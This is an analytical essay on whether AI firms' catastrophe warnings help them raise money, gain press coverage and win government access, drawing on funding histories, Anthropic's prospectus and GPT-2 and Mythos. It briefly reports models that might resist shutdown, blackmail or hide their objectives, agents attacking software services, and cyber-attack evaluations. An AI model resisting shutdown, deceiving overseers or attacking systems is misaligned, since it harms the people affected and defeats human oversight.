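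The closest precedent for experts who warn about their own work comes from universities. Eichenwald and his colleagues trace it to the summer of 1970, when a graduate student, Janet Mertz, described a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, an expert on such viruses, was horrified because the virus could cause cancer in rodents. The argument spread, and in 1975 leading biologists met at Asilomar in California. They had no product to sell, and they recommended that their whole field give up some experiments and accept strict controls on others, which would slow their own research.

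Critics have since accused them of keeping control of the subject by treating it as a technical matter for scientists. The accusation has some merit, since many biologists lobbied against the bills on genetic research that Congress considered in the late 1970s, none of which passed. The fear turned out to be mistaken. After hundreds of experiments, biologists found that added genes nearly always weakened the bacteria, and by the mid-1980s the National Institutes of Health had lifted its restrictions. Pollack agreed that the experiments were safe.

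## Whether warnings help to raise capital

The biologists at Asilomar could warn about their own research without considering investors' reactions. OpenAI's founders needed a lot of money from the start, and they first sought it from people who already feared AI. Nearly all of the industry's capital now comes from technology companies and ordinary fund managers, who invest for different reasons.

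### Backers who already feared AI

In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a return. Altman therefore had a sympathetic reader when he emailed Musk in May 2015 to say that somebody other than Google should develop AI first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would be paid like start-up employees if it worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. The next month Altman sent him a plan that made safety "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it.

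That November, Altman and Greg Brockman hoped to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion instead, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. When OpenAI launched in December, its founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. They named Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business among the backers. The non-profit received far less than $1 billion. OpenAI said in 2024 that Musk had given it less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million.

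Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant of March 2017 accounts for up to a third of that second figure. The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers at the time, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its advisers and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had been discussing the danger with the recipients for years, so they did not need a public warning to win it over.

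Anthropic's first investors were similar. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. The company's announcement promised reliable and steerable AI systems and did not mention extinction. In April 2022 Anthropic announced a $580 million round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He and his companies supplied about $500 million of it. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Amodei later said that Bankman-Fried was optimistic about AI's progress and cared about safety, but that Anthropic had seen enough warning signs to give him only non-voting shares. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried went to prison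 for fraud.

Fear of AI clearly helped to bring in this money. But the backers were afraid before anybody asked them to invest, so the money is better evidence that the founders knew whom to approach than that they frightened anyone into investing. The sums are also small by later standards. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026), and its first two rounds come to half of one per cent of that. Without those rounds, though, there might have been no company for Amazon or Google to invest in. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his strategy of backing careful developers had not worked out as he hoped.

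### What later investors heard

In December 2018 Musk, who had by then left OpenAI's board, wrote to its leaders that the work "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". Donors were not going to give that much. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

In its operating agreement, OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and advised them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it was hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence arrived. The warning about losses is ordinary caution, but the remark about money also suggests to investors that the company might build something powerful enough to change what money is for.

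An email released during the American government's antitrust case against Google shows how one investor was thinking. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had compared their company's ability to train models with Google's and become "very, very worried". Microsoft was years behind, and Scott's worry had nothing to do with catastrophe. He later signed the 2023 extinction statement, so the same person can evidently hold the two fears separately.

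The best record of what Anthropic told investors in private is a fundraising deck from early 2023, which TechCrunch obtained that April. The company planned to spend about $1 billion over eighteen months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. According to the deck, such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and whoever trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic also said it had focused on research for its first year and a half and fully committed to commercial products in September 2022.

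In these extracts, Anthropic sells investors on economic power. A month earlier, it had written in a public essay on its safety views that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably. The two documents are consistent. If the leader in 2026 really will be impossible to catch, investors have a strong reason to want Anthropic to lead, and everyone else has reason to want the leader to be careful. Amodei could have believed both and told each audience the part that concerned it. Still, if Anthropic had thought fear was its best pitch, it would probably have given fear more room in the deck.

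The next investors had clear commercial reasons to invest. Amazon committed $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion a year later, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's cloud as its main supplier, so some of the money went back to Amazon as revenue. Google had a similar arrangement. OpenAI's largest backer in 2025 was SoftBank, which led a round of up to $40 billion. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, talks enthusiastically about superintelligence and has said that he was born to bring it about.

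### The prospectus of October 2026

Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26. Risk factors, the dangers to the investment that the company's lawyers thought it had to disclose to investors, fill 93 of the 335 pages, or about 28%. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing, or no more than about 15%.

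In the sentence that most newspapers quoted, Anthropic writes that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The danger is greatest, it adds, if people misuse or weaponise the systems, if the systems replicate, or if they operate with a high degree of autonomy. Several other passages are more specific:

- Models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stop people from switching them off.
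- Models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure whether they share its aims "may decline as a result".
- Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a flaw in one model could pass into the next.
- After a catastrophic incident, the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the losses.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School, who calls this "not an ordinary technology risk" because the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could advance faster than safety. The article also cites Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who studies share offerings, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

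Companies that offer shares to the public warn of risks mainly because of the Securities Act of 1933. Under section 11 of the act, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out something important, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked the document carefully, but the company usually can't. The damages are roughly the price the buyer paid, capped at the offer price, minus what the shares were later worth.

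A company that leaves out a warning can owe investors very large sums. On November 25, six days after trading began, Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85, $9.15 below the offer price. Across the 980 million shares in the offering, that was a paper loss of about $9 billion. If the price had stayed there and a court had found that Anthropic had kept quiet about a danger that caused the fall, the company could have owed a large part of that sum. A paragraph of warning costs almost nothing by comparison. The Securities and Exchange Commission has tried to encourage shorter risk-factor sections by requiring a summary when they exceed 15 pages, but lawyers mostly add the summary without shortening the section.

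The State of AI argued in September that talk of existential risk had unusually few consequences for Anthropic until it had to appear in a document that officers and directors sign. Shareholders sue over dangers that a company left out, but rarely over dangers that it exaggerated, so signing mainly discourages false reassurance. A company that had warned of extinction in public for years would be wise to mention it in the document even if it privately thought the idea was nonsense. The warning's presence in the document is therefore poor evidence either that Anthropic believes it or that Anthropic uses it to sell shares.

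Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 filing plays the danger down "quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk briefly, and only in the passive voice, and treats the problem of making models share human aims as an ordinary engineering difficulty. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. Other reports of the wording support him. According to the Greek site Newsbeast, Anthropic reports that researchers and policymakers have warned of such risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company acknowledges the concern exists even "within our organization". This wording is odd because Anthropic's own chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

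Lawyers may be responsible for much of this. A risk factor has to explain how something could hurt the investment, so even the passage about models developing too fast for safety measures ends with the statement that this "could adversely affect our business". The founders had more freedom in their letter to shareholders, where they wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". This is closer to a sales pitch, since it presents the danger as a result of the technology's power. But according to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors in 2026 heard much the same argument as readers of the 2023 deck.

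Anthropic also told investors that its warnings could cost them money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its disclosure that its positions on AI safety might lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Possible retaliation includes investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff. *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (Political Wire, 2026) relays Axios' view that Anthropic was obviously referring to the Trump administration, though it didn't name it, and that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. Lawyers would want this disclosure too, but the backlash had already begun, as the company was in court with the Pentagon at the time.

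### The share sale

Strong demand let Anthropic sell 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 that bankers first proposed, and raise $81.3 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* reports that seven technology companies put in a further $26 billion through a private sale. The banks evidently also used their option to sell more shares to the public, because Anthropic later gave the total as about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Joins Direxion’s Trillions ETF* (2026).

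Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. The main American indexes fell to seven-month lows that day over worries about AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A rise of that size is normal. By Ritter's figures, American IPOs since 1980 have gained a little under 20% on average on their first day, mostly because banks tend to set the offer price low.

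Some investors clearly bought for reasons other than the warnings. Nvidia was one of the seven companies in the private sale, two months after Jensen Huang accused AI developers of creating a problem in order to create demand. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all sell chips that Anthropic needs. Index funds have to buy whatever their index contains, and one research firm expected them to take up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, thought that some investors didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Calo and Hanna describe this fear of being left behind, but an investor can feel it without hearing any warnings about extinction.

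### Comparing what companies raised

Anthropic's revenue is a simpler explanation for what investors paid. The table compares the company's annual revenue, as extraETF reported it from the filing, with its valuation in one private funding round in the same year. The last row doubles revenue for the first half of 2026 to give a yearly rate.

| Year | Revenue | Valuation in a private round | Valuation divided by revenue |
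|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $4.1 billion | 100 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $18.4 billion | 48 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $183 billion | 40 |
| 2026 | $32.6 billion (yearly rate) | $965 billion | 30 |

Each year, investors paid less per dollar of revenue, while Amodei's warnings became graver. If the warnings were inflating the price, we might expect the ratio of price to revenue to rise instead. This pattern isn't decisive, because the ratio normally falls as a young company grows and investors have less future growth left to pay for. It does suggest that a story about the future mattered most in 2023, when there was hardly any revenue. The story in that year's pitch deck was about automating the economy.

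The period from May to November 2026 is useful to examine because it includes Coxon's resignation and Amodei's September essay. The offer price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, about 55% more than in May, and some of that increase was newly raised money. Revenue also rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, so little of the increase in valuation is left to attribute to the warnings.

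A defender of the marketing theory could answer that the warnings helped to produce the revenue. Anthropic emphasises safety when it courts business customers, and some of them may have chosen Claude because Anthropic seemed more careful. If so, comparing valuation with revenue misses part of the warnings' effect. The objection is fair, but it replaces the claim that warnings work by frightening investors with the claim that they work by reassuring customers.

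Companies that warn less have also raised large sums. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI, raised $75 billion in June, $6.3 billion less than Anthropic did. The comparison is imperfect because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and Musk has been warning about AI since 2014. The French developer Mistral is a better comparison. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". Mistral raised $113 million in June 2023, about four weeks after it was founded and before it had released anything. Anthropic's first round raised a similar amount, $124 million.

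Two other start-ups can be compared without revenue as a confounding factor. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and promised to sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which puts much less emphasis on catastrophic risk. Investors valued it at $12 billion that July, also before it had released a product. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invested in both. Safe Superintelligence's higher valuation slightly supports the marketing theory, but Sutskever's standing as one of the most celebrated researchers in the field may also explain it.

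One experiment suggests that the founders' reputation may explain more of a start-up's success in raising capital than warnings do. In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws (2017) sent some 4,500 investors emails about 21 start-ups and varied at random what each email revealed. Information about the founding team made investors about 13% more likely to click for details. Information about sales or existing backers had no clear effect on the average investor. Clicking on an email is a much smaller commitment than investing $100 million, but researchers could use the same design to test the effect of an extinction warning.

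OpenAI evidently didn't need Altman to keep repeating his warnings to raise record sums. His bluntest warnings came in 2015 and early 2023. Microsoft agreed to its largest investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023, after ChatGPT came out and four months before Altman signed the extinction statement. SoftBank's round followed in 2025, when he had been sounding optimistic for more than a year. His earlier warnings may, however, have built a reputation that he could still draw on.

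The warnings may even have lowered what Anthropic could raise. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. A fund manager who believes Amodei's warnings are sincere has to allow that he might one day hold back a profitable model.

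### What a share price can show

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists can look for an effect more directly, with a method called an event study. They work out how much a share would have been expected to move on the day of some piece of news, given what the market did, and subtract this from how much it actually moved. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

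Here *β* (beta) measures how strongly the share price usually responds to the market, and *α* (alpha) is its usual daily drift. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading days, often a hundred or more. Suppose a company has a beta of 1.5 and an alpha of zero, and its chief executive gives four warnings.

| Invented warning | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
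| First | +1.0% | +1.5% | +4.0% | +2.5 points |
| Second | −2.0% | −3.0% | −2.0% | +1.0 point |
| Third | +2.0% | +3.0% | +1.0% | −2.0 points |
| Fourth | 0.0% | 0.0% | +3.0% | +3.0 points |

After the second warning, the share price fell by less than expected on such a bad day for the market, so the abnormal return was positive. After the third, the price rose by less than expected, so the abnormal return was negative. The average abnormal return across the four warnings was about 1.1 percentage points.

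Whether that average means anything depends on how much the share price normally moves. If the share's abnormal return on an ordinary day is typically about 3 points up or down, an average over four days has a margin of error of about 3 points, so 1.1 could easily be luck. With forty warnings and the same average, the margin would shrink to about 0.9 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. Eugene Fama and three colleagues pooled 940 stock splits in the 1969 paper that made the method popular.

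One obvious event to test for Anthropic is Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier, published on Monday, November 30, which called for a federal law to slow the most capable models. The shares closed that day at $106.45, up 15.9% from $91.88 on Friday. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). With an assumed beta of 1.5, the expected return was about 2.2%, which leaves an abnormal return of nearly 14 percentage points. Even a beta of 3 would leave more than 11.

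The beta has to be assumed because the shares had traded on only six days before the essay, too few to show how the stock usually responded to the market or how much it moved on an ordinary day. The available evidence suggests that large moves were normal. The shares had fallen below the offer price on November 24 and then gained about 11% on the Friday before the essay. They rose another 8.3% on December 3, the day Nasdaq announced that they would join its main index, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German article about the stock.

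Other news could also explain that Monday's rise in Anthropic's shares. MSCI, which compiles indexes that many funds copy, was due to add Anthropic on December 1, and such funds usually buy just before the change takes effect. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) linked the shares' rise to this addition on Monday morning. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* also lists an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's revenue could soon approach $89 billion a year. Amodei also said that the company had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which seems like bad news. Several cybersecurity companies rose by 8% to 12% the same day, so a common cause may have lifted their shares and Anthropic's. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, calls the essay the trigger but says nobody can show that it caused the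 rally.

Coincidences of timing can easily mislead, as an older example shows. Nvidia's market value first passed $1 trillion on May 30, 2023, the day the Statement on AI Risk came out. Its shares had been climbing since it published an unusually high sales forecast six days earlier. Someone who didn't know about the forecast might wrongly conclude that the extinction warning had increased chip sales.

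Even if the November essay did raise the price, that would not show why. Investors might have thought, as the marketing theory holds, that a model dangerous enough to need a speed limit must be valuable. But they might instead have expected the proposed law to hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, as Sacks would say, or expected a slower race to cost less.

The rise didn't bring Anthropic any money directly either, since it had already sold its shares. A higher share price makes it cheaper to raise more money later and to pay staff in stock. It also benefits existing holders, who may be able to sell as many as 303 million previously restricted securities from December 15. A convincing study of whether warnings raise share prices would need dozens of warnings from several listed developers, on days without other important news, but OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027.

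## Whether warnings bring media attention and access to government

News coverage and meetings with ministers are easier to observe than a warning's effect on a share price. The clearest cases are two models that their developers announced but declined to release, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Amodei and Jack Clark, who were OpenAI's research director and policy director in 2019, were involved in both. OpenAI warned about fake text and Anthropic about computer hacking, which are both far less severe than extinction.

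### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, a program that could continue any opening sentence in passable prose. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a much smaller version. It had already let some journalists try the full model, and the Guardian and Wired ran headlines describing it as too dangerous to release.

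Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while stopping other scientists from reproducing its work. The timing also looks suspicious, because less than four weeks later OpenAI announced a company that would take investors' money. But OpenAI had said at the start that it wasn't sure its decision was right and had called it an experiment, a caveat missing from the headlines.

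That September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model slightly larger than GPT-2, in full, and it attracted little notice outside the field. The comparison is imperfect because the novelty had worn off by then, but it suggests that much of the coverage of GPT-2 was due to OpenAI's refusal to release it.

Researchers at Cornell who worked with OpenAI asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model averaged 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public. In August two students at Brown University announced they had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Olson writes in The Straits Times that all that happened was that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

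She is right about GPT-2, but the problem OpenAI warned about was real. Machine-written spam and fake articles became common a few years later, once companies had released models much better than GPT-2.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic wrote in its technical report on Mythos that it had decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the company said a user could direct Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a few companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before anyone else had a similar model.

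The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and several other large banks to warn them about the model. By Friday the Bank of Canada had held a similar meeting, and the Bank of England was planning one. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the American meeting on Fox News but said the bankers were already in town. That makes the meeting slightly less dramatic than the headlines suggested.

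Press coverage probably did not cause a meeting held on the day of the announcement. Anthropic had discussed the model's abilities with American officials beforehand, so the private briefing probably mattered more than the public warning. The government took the briefing seriously even though Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon that week.

Critics suspected that the warnings were a sales campaign. Altman called the messaging fear-based marketing and said that doomerism hadn't helped, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian in an interview summarised by Claw Times that Anthropic had not "substantiated" its claims. *Against Credulous AI Hype* disagrees with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who thought Anthropic was giving up hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue by holding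 Mythos back. The essay objects that he gave no source for the figure, and that ahead of its share sale Anthropic might have been building excitement about a model that wasn't ready.

Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, points out that AI models had been finding software flaws for years. On one well-known test, Mythos scored 83.1% and Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%. Newport considers this solid progress but not a leap. The improvement looks larger when measured by failures, since Mythos failed about half as often.

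The best independent evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos couldn't complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial control systems.

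The following month the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In February the institute had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that rate. The institute couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

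These simulations had no human defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them on writing exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

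Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose to about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

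Anthropic's claim was therefore largely accurate about exploits, but its accuracy about finding flaws is less certain. This is evidence against the theory that the company invented the danger to win attention. It is weaker evidence against Altman's version, because an accurate warning can also be an advertisement. Anthropic was telling large companies that they needed protection that only it could supply at the time.

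It is harder to say whether Mythos was too dangerous to release. If Glasswing's members repaired the worst flaws before a later release, that release would have looked harmless even if an earlier one would have been dangerous. Sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos on several tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

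Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it passes risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. On June 12, three days after the release, the American government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and the newest Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

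The dispute seems to have been about whether users could get around the safeguards. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of a broad way to do so. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. Officials had heard for two months how dangerous the model was, so they may have found it hard to accept that it was now safe to sell.

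### Who gets into the room

On May 16, 2023, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI's risks. He had dined with about sixty House members the evening before. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies pleading with Congress to regulate them. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run a new AI regulator, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Few chief executives get such a friendly hearing. When Zuckerberg testified in 2018, senators questioned him for about five hours over a data scandal.

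Altman's warnings probably helped him gain access to government, but so did ChatGPT, which was then one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. IBM's Christina Montgomery testified beside him, although her company was not known for warning of catastrophe. Most of the important meetings included people from both kinds of company.

| Meeting | Executives and staff who warn of catastrophe | Those who mostly don't |
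|---|---|---|
| White House, May 4, 2023 | Altman, Amodei | Pichai, Nadella |
| British prime minister, May 24, 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | None |
| First closed Senate forum, September 2023 | Altman, Musk | Zuckerberg, Huang, Pichai, Nadella |
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk | Representatives of Meta, Nvidia and Cohere |
| UN Security Council briefings | Clark (2023), Altman and Amodei (2026) | LeCun (2024) |

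The two meetings in May 2023 are the best evidence that warnings bring access to government. Anthropic earned $41 million that year and Meta about $135 billion, yet the White House invited Amodei but not Zuckerberg. An official explained that the meeting was for companies leading the field. That may fully explain the choice, since Anthropic was one of very few companies able to train a frontier model. But Meta could train large models too, so Anthropic's reputation for safety may also have helped.

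By September, running a large technology company was enough to get a meeting with senators, even for executives who didn't warn of catastrophe. Zuckerberg and Huang joined Musk and Altman at the first of the Senate's AI forums, which was closed to reporters and the public. Senator Josh Hawley called it a giant cocktail party for the industry. When Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, asked who thought the government should regulate AI, everyone raised a hand, so even the executives who don't warn of catastrophe were willing to support regulation in general terms.

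The warnings seem to have affected the agenda of the Bletchley Park summit more than the guest list. The British government devoted the summit to frontier risks, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned "catastrophic" harm. Companies that dislike such talk also attended. The French government's summit in February 2025 gave more attention to investment, and Vice President JD Vance said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety, but the large developers were still welcome.

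Huang has since influenced policy without talking about extinction. In July 2025 he met President Trump, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume selling one of its AI chips to China. Amodei had campaigned for tighter controls on such sales. He also had access to officials, but Huang ran a larger company and had a more welcome message.

Altman and Amodei were invited to address the Security Council in September 2026, when warnings about AI were widespread. They spoke on September 23, fifteen days after Coxon's resignation and eleven days after Amodei's essay on pacing. Amodei appeared on *Face the Nation* the weekend his essay came out. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) complain that Coxon's statement had set off a "mass panic" in which nobody could make sound policy, and say that lawmakers could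 use existing laws instead.

Real events also drove that coverage. In the same week, newspapers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked a second software service, RubyGems, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Editors and diplomats would probably have wanted to hear from the two companies even if Amodei had written nothing.

### What two studies of influence found

Invitations show who was present, but not what they said in private or whether it worked. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) tried to find out through 17 expert interviews, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which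 ones mattered in AI.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards certain problems and remedies | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers and supplying computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models or selecting flattering ones | 9 |
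| Status | Officials' deference to famous executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |

The interviewees described companies trying to set the agenda by arguing that America must beat China, that regulation would harm innovation, and that open-source software drives growth. These are not the arguments we would expect if companies used talk of extinction as a lobbying tool. Some executives also used their status to play the danger down, telling officials that people who really build AI aren't afraid of it.

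The companies came closest to making a safety argument when they promoted their own voluntary rules, including Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities. One expert thought these rules essentially set the agenda for regulation. Another complained that companies drew attention to text and images and away from policing, military uses and surveillance. This complaint resembles the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms, though the expert did not mention extinction.

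Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts also thought that American AI policy had not been captured yet.

The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before California's frontier AI law and Amodei's recent essays. Experts can report only what they have noticed. Still, a congressional staff member who had heard lobbyists use extinction as an argument would have had every opportunity to say so.

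Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and read 100 news articles for signs of them. They took 25 articles from their own discussion forum and 75 from Reuters, from the months around the British, South Korean and French AI summits. Two people read each article separately and then settled their differences.

The researchers found 249 instances. The most frequent category was influence over public debate and knowledge, followed by breaking or stretching laws such as those on privacy and copyright. Forty-nine articles contained an argument that the researchers thought companies or governments were using to justify capture. They sorted these arguments into 11 groups. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15), followed by appeals to the national interest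 and to competitiveness (12). Existential risk was not one of the 11, even though the first period included the Bletchley summit.

The coding involved a lot of judgement. On the first reading, the two coders marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common in 35. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the forum but 3% of those from Reuters.

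The study also had limited ability to detect the kind of capture that Sacks and Andreessen allege. Its categories include hype and "ethics washing", which covers safetywashing, but almost all the arguments it counted were against regulation. A reader using these categories might not mark a chief executive's request for strict rules as capture.

The two studies suggest that the AI industry's lobbying up to early 2025 consisted mostly of opposing rules, and that warnings of extinction played little part in it. They don't rule out that one or two companies used warnings successfully. Birhane and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,000 news articles about AI, which found that journalists quoted companies far more than anyone else and that none of the 25 most-quoted people and organisations came from civil society. This suggests that AI executives can get press coverage without predicting catastrophe.

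### The philanthropies

Some of the people who warn most persistently about catastrophic risk in Washington don't work for AI companies. Open Philanthropy's fellowship in Senator Heinrich's office was part of a larger effort. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was paying for fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, mainly through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards distant dangers and licensing rules that would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, to which the foundation had personal and financial ties.

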